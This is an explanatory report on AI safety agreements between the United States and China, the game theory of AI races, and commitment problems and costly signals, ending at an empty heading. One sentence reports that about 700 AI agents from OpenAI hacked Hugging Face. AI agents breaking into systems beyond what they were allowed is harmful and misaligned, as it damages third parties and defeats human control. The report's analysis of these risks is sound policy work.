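# Mistrust between rival states, AI safety agreements, and the fragility created by mutual hacking and control

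## What would an AI safety agreement between rivals contain, and what exists so far?

In an AI safety agreement between rival states, governments that compete over artificial intelligence try to reduce a danger that threatens them both. The danger might be an AI system that escapes its operators, a weapon that terrorists build with a model's help, or a military system that starts a fight nobody ordered. The United States and China matter most because companies in those two countries make the most powerful models. Neither government trusts the other, and each fears that a deal would restrict it while its rival cheated. Rival states in this position can also spy on each other, threaten sabotage, and try to control each other's chips and data centres. These methods can partly substitute for trust, but they can also create new dangers.

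Chinese and US officials describe the goal in similar words. At a meeting with Donald Trump in November 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", in remarks quoted by the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the two governments have announced no agreement that requires either to hold back a model or lets either check what the other is doing.

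### What makes an agreement hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Training one takes a lot of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Engineers measure compute by the number of chips or the total number of calculations. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Discussions of agreements pay so much attention to compute because it is the physical part of AI, and a building that holds tens of thousands of chips is harder to hide than a new algorithm, which can cross a border unseen. The danger that worries many researchers most is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it.

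Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why states that share a fear may still not reach a deal. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, counting everything the player cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Suppose a cap on training is worth 3 to each of two states while both respect it, and a state that secretly breaks it gets 4 (the numbers are invented). Mutual compliance is then not an equilibrium, because each state does better by cheating if the other complies. If the rival would detect cheating and respond soon enough to cut the cheater's payoff to 2, mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium, even without more goodwill between the states.

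A credible agreement therefore needs a reason to comply, a way to detect cheating and a response to it. Checking whether the other party is complying is usually called verification. The three elements can partly replace each other. If a state would hold back anyway for its own reasons, its rival has little need to verify. But even good inspection is of little use if the injured party cannot act on what it finds.

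### From exchanging notes to a verified pause

Possible agreements form a rough ladder, on which each step up asks a state to believe or check more about its rival.

The least demanding agreement would be to exchange information about how each side tests models, what dangers it has found and which safeguards work. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest starting with a few technical risks: hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and model errors that could badly damage infrastructure. Neither side gives up any capability, so there is no promise to police. But each must believe that what it hears is roughly true and that its rival will not turn what it learns into a weapon, which may be a lot to ask. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export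 control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the talks as a way to understand China's vulnerabilities, and even "how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who reads her remarks has a reason to share less. Restricted access to models is another obstacle. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, as of July 2026 Washington allowed only approved US users to work with Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities. Chinese experts could hear about tests of such a model but could not repeat them.

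Incident notification goes a step further by committing each state to warn the other when something has gone wrong, for instance when a model has broken into outside networks. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that such a system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. He thinks it would need designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. The state that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered an attack would blame an accident, just as it would if its model had acted out of control. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a state cannot easily tell whether its rival had no incident to report or chose not to report one. The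 rival government may also not know about an incident at a private company. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A government can use an official hotline to report such an event only if the company tells it, and Lim and Kok list the absence of the private sector as a gap in the American proposal.

Restraint here means holding back AI development or use that both sides consider dangerous, and its first real form is a limit on particular uses. Two governments might agree not to use AI to make biological weapons or to decide on a nuclear launch. Such a promise is hard to check. An inspector who sees an officer approve each strike today cannot know whether the software will still wait for that approval in a war. Each side mostly has to believe that the other has its own reasons to comply, as it plausibly does with nuclear launch. A government's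 promise about its own conduct also does not cover private users. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source, and people who download such a model can alter it without the developer's knowledge.

Limits on training restrict what a country builds. The parties might agree not to start training runs above a fixed amount of compute, or not to start any without prior safety tests. Each would then want to find out how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are computing, without revealing its own secrets. Both would fear breakout, in which one party secretly advances while the other keeps to the agreement.

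A verified pause is the most demanding kind of agreement. Both sides stop training frontier models for a time, and each confirms that the other has stopped. Even if inspectors find every declared data centre idle, they still have to rule out undeclared ones. They also have to work quickly, because a compliant party needs time to detect a breakout and respond before the advantage is lost. This response window may be short if AI progress is fast. The parties would also need to agree in advance how the pause ends, since a state that expects its rival to resume first has a reason to prepare in secret.

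Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that he would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

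Analysts also disagree about how much Washington and Beijing should try to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines on issues like AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side adopts safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other about them, without bargaining.

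The parallel approach can begin without any verification, but it covers only what each state would do regardless of its rival. It offers nothing to a government that would pause if and only if the other paused. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on whether each side would give up the dangerous activities alone. Keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions is probably something each side would do alone, but slowing the development of frontier models, on current evidence, is not.

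### The diplomatic record, 2024 to 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Later that year Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, each declared that humans must keep control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. This is the clearest example so far of a parallel limit on use, though MacCarthy and Schonander stress that it was not a formal agreement. Diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither leader made his policy conditional on the other's.

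Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced much less in writing about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. What is known about AI comes from officials' remarks. Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. These statements are compatible, but Bessent named a purpose and Guo only a format. Lim and Kok write that the two sides discussed the idea in May without formalising it. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, and credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Asia Times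 (2026) reported that, before the next summit, other Chinese commentators and state media were arguing that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

The September talks produced more. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI part of these talks as the first dialogue on the subject under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Discussing AI in a trade forum could encourage the two governments to bargain over AI safety and export controls together. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged them to keep AI risk apart from export controls, and Roytburg reports that looser controls on advanced chips were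 among Xi's main requests that week.

In public the leaders sounded far apart. On the morning of 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The written results came at the end of the visit, and the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts:

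- The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents".
- China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents".

The U.S. and Chinese texts match in substance but differ on the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House stated that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither the Chinese text nor the state news agency's bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used the term.

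The US and China committed in writing to talk and to open a communication channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Earlier channels give some reason for doubt. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

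In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would next share methods for testing advanced models before release and use a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

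Accounts differ most on the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met again. In Xinhua's written account, only Xi calls for coordination on AI safety and for human control, while Trump's reported remarks concern the wider relationship and Taiwan. The account does not mention military AI or report a session of the dialogue due that month. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the less established outlet BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on guardrails, which Xinhua's account does not mention. It added that Washington had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

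Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the fuller quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), his wording shifted from humans taking part in "any military decisions" to AI not being autonomous for "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower. An air-defence system that picks its own targets makes military decisions all day, but few commanders would call each interception a major action. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

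### Where these results sit on the ladder

Information exchange is the best-established element. Both governments have committed to it in writing, and China says they have held one session. The plan to share testing methods, however, comes from Bessent's speech, not the joint September commitments. Both written texts include incident notification as an intention, but it has no public thresholds, staff or procedures, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would work in a crisis.

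Two declarations cover particular uses of AI. Both leaders endorsed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and each side has strong reasons of its own to comply with it. The 2026 understanding on military AI would matter more, because it concerns weapons that both armed forces may want to use, but the only source for it is one American official's spoken account, which the Chinese text does not confirm. Neither declaration came with an announced means of verification. The record contains no written or spoken commitment to limits on training or to a verified pause.

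## Why would two states that both fear an AI disaster still race?

Game theory gives two possible reasons why two governments might race even though both expect unrestrained AI development to end badly. Each state may gain by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Or each would gladly hold back if the other did too, but doubts that it will. The remedies differ, so it matters which of these describes the United States and China.

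### Two games in one table

Suppose that each state chooses once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Four payoffs describe what one of the states gets:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | C | S |
| The state races | T | R |

For each state, C is the value of both restraining, T is the value of breaking out by racing while the other restrains, R is the value of both racing, and S is the value of restraining while the other races. Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, so C is higher than R. Neither wants to restrain while the other races, so R is higher than S. This leaves open whether T or C is higher.

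If T is above C, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets a higher payoff from racing whether its rival restrains itself (T beats C) or races (R beats S). Both therefore race and end up with R, though both would have preferred C. The invented training cap in the previous section had this structure until detection and a response lowered the payoff from cheating. More trust would not have helped, because a state that felt sure of its rival's restraint would have seen a good moment to break out.

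If C is above T, the game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to states. In the story, if all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter will leave if he suspects that another is about to. Mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria in this game.

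### How much confidence restraint requires

In an assurance game the right choice depends on p, the chance that a state gives to its rival's restraint. A state that restrains can expect pC + (1 − p)S. A state that races can expect pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint is at least as good when

pC + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)R.

Moving the terms around gives p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S), and therefore

p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

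A state loses R − S if it trusts its rival and restrains while the rival races, and C − T if it distrusts its rival and races when the rival would have restrained. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more confident a state must be that its rival will restrain before it does so too.

If C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), so a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If restraining alone is much worse, perhaps because a rival with far better AI could dictate terms, and S is −4 instead, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 percent. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, by the same margin as before. But if each thinks the other is 75 percent likely to restrain, both will restrain when S is 0 and race when S is −4.

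Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives competition between states more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about S, the payoff from being exploited. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead. Its advocates wrote that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

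### How protective steps reduce trust

The states' own actions can also lower the estimate p. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz called this mechanism the security dilemma. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they acquire power out of fear of attack, and their power makes others afraid. In Jervis's version, the steps that make one state safer often make another less safe, whatever the first state intends. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had reason to worry even if Britain planned to do neither.

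AI fits this pattern. A state may train a model to find software flaws so it can repair its own networks, but the same model can find flaws in its rival's networks. A new data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner wants to cure diseases or win a war. The rival lowers its estimate of p and builds more, which gives the first state a reason to lower its own estimate.

Planners may also stop considering mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider the case in which neither built.

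Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants. He defines a trustworthy state as one "willing to reciprocate cooperation", as quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit it. In the table above, a rival is trustworthy if its own C is above its own T. A state can believe its rival is trustworthy and still race, because the rival may not trust it back. Suppose each state is 80 percent sure that the other is trustworthy, and 80 percent sure that a trustworthy rival would risk restraint. Each then sees only a 64 percent chance that the other will hold back, just under the two-thirds needed when S is 0, so both race even if both are trustworthy.

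An outsider watching that race could easily mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma. So although American and Chinese developers are competing hard, we can infer little from this about which game their governments are in.

### What models of the race add

A competitor can race by cutting a few precautions or nearly all of them, though the table treats racing as a single act. Researchers have used several models to study how many precautions a competitor would cut.

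*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

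With two teams, an enmity of 1, μ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it would be 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams would remove the risk. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because skill then counts for more and skipping precautions gains a team relatively little.

In this model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. If the two teams learn their capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two-thirds. With μ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, one-third when each knows only its own, and five-twelfths when each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a team that sees a rival close behind. But the model favours racing by assuming that no team can decline to compete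 and that, at full enmity, no team considers a disaster worse than defeat.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the idea to two states and adds luck, so the better performer no longer wins automatically. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises that chance by more.

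The model's results on information are more mixed. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If small leads nearly settle the race, it is safer for each state to know only its own capability; otherwise it is safer for both to know both. In one example, the safer arrangement changes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale that runs to 1.44 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning. Nobody has measured the equivalent for AI, so the model cannot show whether the United States and China would be safer with a clear view of each other's progress.

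Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By the time Washington learned of the error in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is a good example of false beliefs making a race worse, but it is a weaker test of the model, because the danger was a larger arsenal and the model concerns accidents caused by hasty development.

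*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races between states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

States may care about their rank as well as about what AI does to them. Suppose a state's payoff is its own capability minus 0.8 times its rival's, and racing adds 3 units of capability at a cost of 1. Compared with mutual restraint, a state that races alone gains 2, a state that restrains alone loses 2.4, and if both race, each loses 0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it includes no disaster and describes governments that care only about relative power, so it cannot show that states would race when both feared a disaster.

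### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by supporters of an American race to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. These supporters expect superintelligence to give the first country that builds it a decisive military advantage, and they think other states understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a race is a terrible idea.

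If an American AI project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a strong reason to attack it before completion, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and electricity involved would make that difficult. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States had no lead to give it time for safety work. Good security would not solve the problem, because China would keep up if its spies could steal the results and would have more reason to attack if they could not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* also argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

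A state that got through all this might still lose control of its own system. The system would probably have to improve very quickly to overwhelm every other military and every competing AI, which would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it. A system able to defeat a great power could also defeat the state that built it. Even a system that obeyed orders would give a few people enormous power over their own country, which conflicts with the project's purpose of defending democracy.

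Katzke and Futerman conclude that mutual restraint (C) has a higher payoff than a breakout (T). Their illustrative payoffs, arranged as their text implies, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for a breakout, 1 for a race and 0 for restraining alone. By the formula above, a state should restrain itself even if it thinks there is only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's argument about conflict and control assume much of its conclusion, though the argument seems strong. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and hold that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer mutual restraint. That does not follow if the gain from winning the race is large enough. They also accept that a state may rationally build a dangerous system. In their example, the United States sees a 10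 percent risk of ruin if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers ruin and a Chinese superintelligence equally bad, it will choose to build.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the winner's chance of losing control is below 10 percent, and an assurance game when it is above. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that a state without AI cannot retaliate once its rival has a working system, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. But how bad it is to lose affects S, and the type of game depends on C and T.

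This is correct, but fear of defeat still matters because the worse defeat would be, the more a state needs to trust its rival. Suppose, with the post's other assumptions, that the winner has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state needs to be about 44 percent confident that its rival will show restraint. If defeat is five times as bad as victory is good, it needs to be about 71 percent confident. Ash's worry could therefore prevent an agreement, even though it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

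*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds a similar dividing line. In its model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and one of them always ends up building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most human mental work. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss from the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from a better chance of coming first exceeds this loss, and an assurance game when it does not. In the assurance game, the trust threshold is the gain divided by the loss. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain is 20 percent of 10, or 2. A shared loss of 1 makes accelerating the better choice whatever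 the rival does, a loss of 3 gives the familiar threshold of two-thirds, and a loss of 20 lowers it to 10 percent.

In this model, a country never wants to hold back while its rival accelerates, however great the harm, because one accelerating country is enough to cause all of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins has none. A second racer therefore adds to the danger, and a state may want to pause even if its rival does not.

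The result depends on how the cost of a catastrophe compares with the value of a safe win. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues chart, their formulas give these ranges:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | What a self-interested state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever its rival does |
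| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if confident enough that its rival will pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever its rival does |

At a cost of 3, the state would need to be about 48 percent confident. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the upper boundary from 8.9 to about 2.2, because a sprint then does less to improve the odds of winning. If one state is ahead, there is also a range in which it pauses and the other races to overtake it.

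These numbers show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but not that it does so now. Roussel and colleagues write that the room for one currently appears limited. Their model also makes pausing very attractive by assuming that a state that pauses can still win and that its AI is then perfectly safe. In reality, researchers might spend years on a pause without learning how to control superintelligence. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, the paper cites opinion polls, expert statements, new safety institutes and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. This is reasonable evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence of whether a leader would rather risk a catastrophe than a rival's victory, which is the comparison that matters in the model.

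### The beliefs that divide the two camps

The most obvious disagreement is about how likely and how damaging a loss of control would be. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether states will stop once the danger becomes large enough, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

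Whether states race may also depend on how far AI is ahead of safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the firms are tied, they pause if AI is slightly ahead of safety and race if it is far ahead. One likely reason is that a larger gap takes longer to close, while each further step in the model adds no more danger than the last. If the same holds for governments, it would be a mistake for them to wait until the danger is obvious before negotiating.

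The camps also disagree about how long a lead would last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If he is right, the prize for winning and the penalty for holding back alone are both huge. But Katzke and Futerman expect that the rapid progress needed to make a short lead permanent would also make AI hard to control. Slower progress would make control easier, but it would also give a state that falls behind time to catch up. The case for racing is therefore strongest for someone who expects AI to improve fast enough to overwhelm a great power and still obey its makers. That is possible, but supporters of racing usually don't defend the assumption well enough.

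Finally, whether a state races depends partly on what its rival wants. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security above all, so a state gains little from a breakout if its rival is no threat. A state that seeks dominance would gain much more, and one that considers its engineers competent would also see little reason to hold back. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if C is above T for both states. If only one of Washington and Beijing fears a loss of control, the worried government has good reason to expect the other to break out, and it may race despite its own fears.

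## Why can't the rivals simply promise restraint?

If Washington and Beijing both preferred mutual restraint to a breakout, and each knew the other did, talking should be enough to achieve it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it "farfetched" that two states would miss the better outcome of a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem. But AI may also change how powerful each state is. A state that sincerely promises moderation today may later have both the power and a reason to break its word, and there is no court or police force above states to enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

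### Why a weakening state may act early

In Fearon's model, two states bargain repeatedly over a prize while one of them grows stronger. Once it has grown, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, so its rival will get only what it could have won by fighting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 1 in total and pays 0.1 each period, and that each state values a payment next period at 0.9 of the same payment today. The weakening state can expect 0.4 from fighting now, after war's losses, but only 0.1 from fighting in any later period. If the rising state hands over all of today's payment and later concedes only that 0.1, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to the weakening state, so it does better by fighting now. Even if the rising state later conceded everything it could not win in a war, which is 0.2 if war destroys a tenth of the prize,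 peace would be worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

A binding promise would solve the problem. If the weakening state could count on a third of the prize from the next period on, peace would be worth 0.4 to it, as much as war. The rising state would keep two-thirds, worth 0.6 today, which is more than the 0.5 it would get from a war now. Giving the weakening state slightly more than a third would therefore leave both better off than war. But both states know that in the next period the rising state could cut its rival's share from a third to a tenth without provoking a war.

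The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the weakening state's prospects fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in four steps, through 0.34, 0.27 and 0.19, the rising state could keep the peace by handing over each period's payment. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, first strikes, and wars over territory that is a source of strength.

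Powell also gives a simple condition for fighting when states are patient. If a war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the weakening state prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 30 percent of the prize, the rise must exceed 43 percentage points, and if it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. A nuclear war would surely destroy that much, so a worried government has reason to look for something less destructive, such as sabotage or a faster AI programme of its own. However, the formula assumes that a fight settles the matter permanently, and sabotage might not.

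This result requires neither greed nor misjudgement. Fearon stresses that the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there despite its promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

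### How large a shift AI might bring

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to a United States that gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning that it could get its way against every other state indefinitely. To avoid being attacked before it gains this advantage, the United States would have to convince its adversaries that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them. Under this strategy, which the paper calls restraint, the United States could still build powerful AI but would limit how it used it. A pause on training would not remove the problem, because the country in the lead when the pause ended could resume its progress towards the same advantage.

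It is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, and Fearon himself doubts it in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never test. He points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. If he is right, the shift in power and the temptation to act early would both be much smaller than many people fear. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even a false belief in a coming advantage could lead to an attack.

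The blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The leader would therefore have to promise not to attack competitors that are catching up, and not to use AI against them afterwards.

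### When a costly signal persuades

Patell and Guest model the promise of restraint as a game between a leader, which is on course for a decisive advantage, and a rival. A restrained leader would gain nothing from using that advantage against the rival, while an aggressive one would gain a lot. Only the leader knows which type it is. The leader first chooses a signal, such as a pledge with a penalty for breaking it. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive conflict, which ends the game, or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

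The signal can carry four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | Yes, if the cost is at least the gain from trampling |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey published limits | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding of that research | No |
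| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the cost is at least the gain from trampling |

Suppose that a preventive conflict costs each side 2, that being trampled costs the rival 10, and that trampling is worth 6 to an aggressive leader. If the leader faces a penalty of 7 for breaking its promise, it will keep the promise whatever its type, and the rival can safely wait. The rival still learns nothing about the leader's character, because an aggressive leader would give the same pledge to avoid an early conflict. (There is one exception. An aggressive leader that dreads leaving its advantage unused more than it dreads an immediate conflict may refuse to give the pledge.)

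Money spent regardless of later conduct has no such effect. A restrained leader would pay up to 2 to avoid the conflict, while an aggressive leader would pay up to 8 because it also expects to gain 6 from trampling the rival. So in this game, a very expensive gesture of goodwill would, if anything, be a sign of aggression.

With these numbers, the rival will wait if it sees at most a 20 percent chance of being trampled, which is the harm from conflict divided by the harm from being trampled. If it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the leader would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that the leader would then abuse it, the overall chance is 15 percent, so it would wait. This is why Patell and Guest think modest signals could help, even though none of them would convince a rival that was sure it would be trampled.

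The model also allows a restrained leader to turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival attacks if the chance of this is above the same 20 percent. This assumes that a newly aggressive leader would break its promise, but in the example a penalty of 7 would still deter it. A change of leaders is most dangerous when the new leaders value domination too much for the existing penalty to deter them.

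### What the United States could offer

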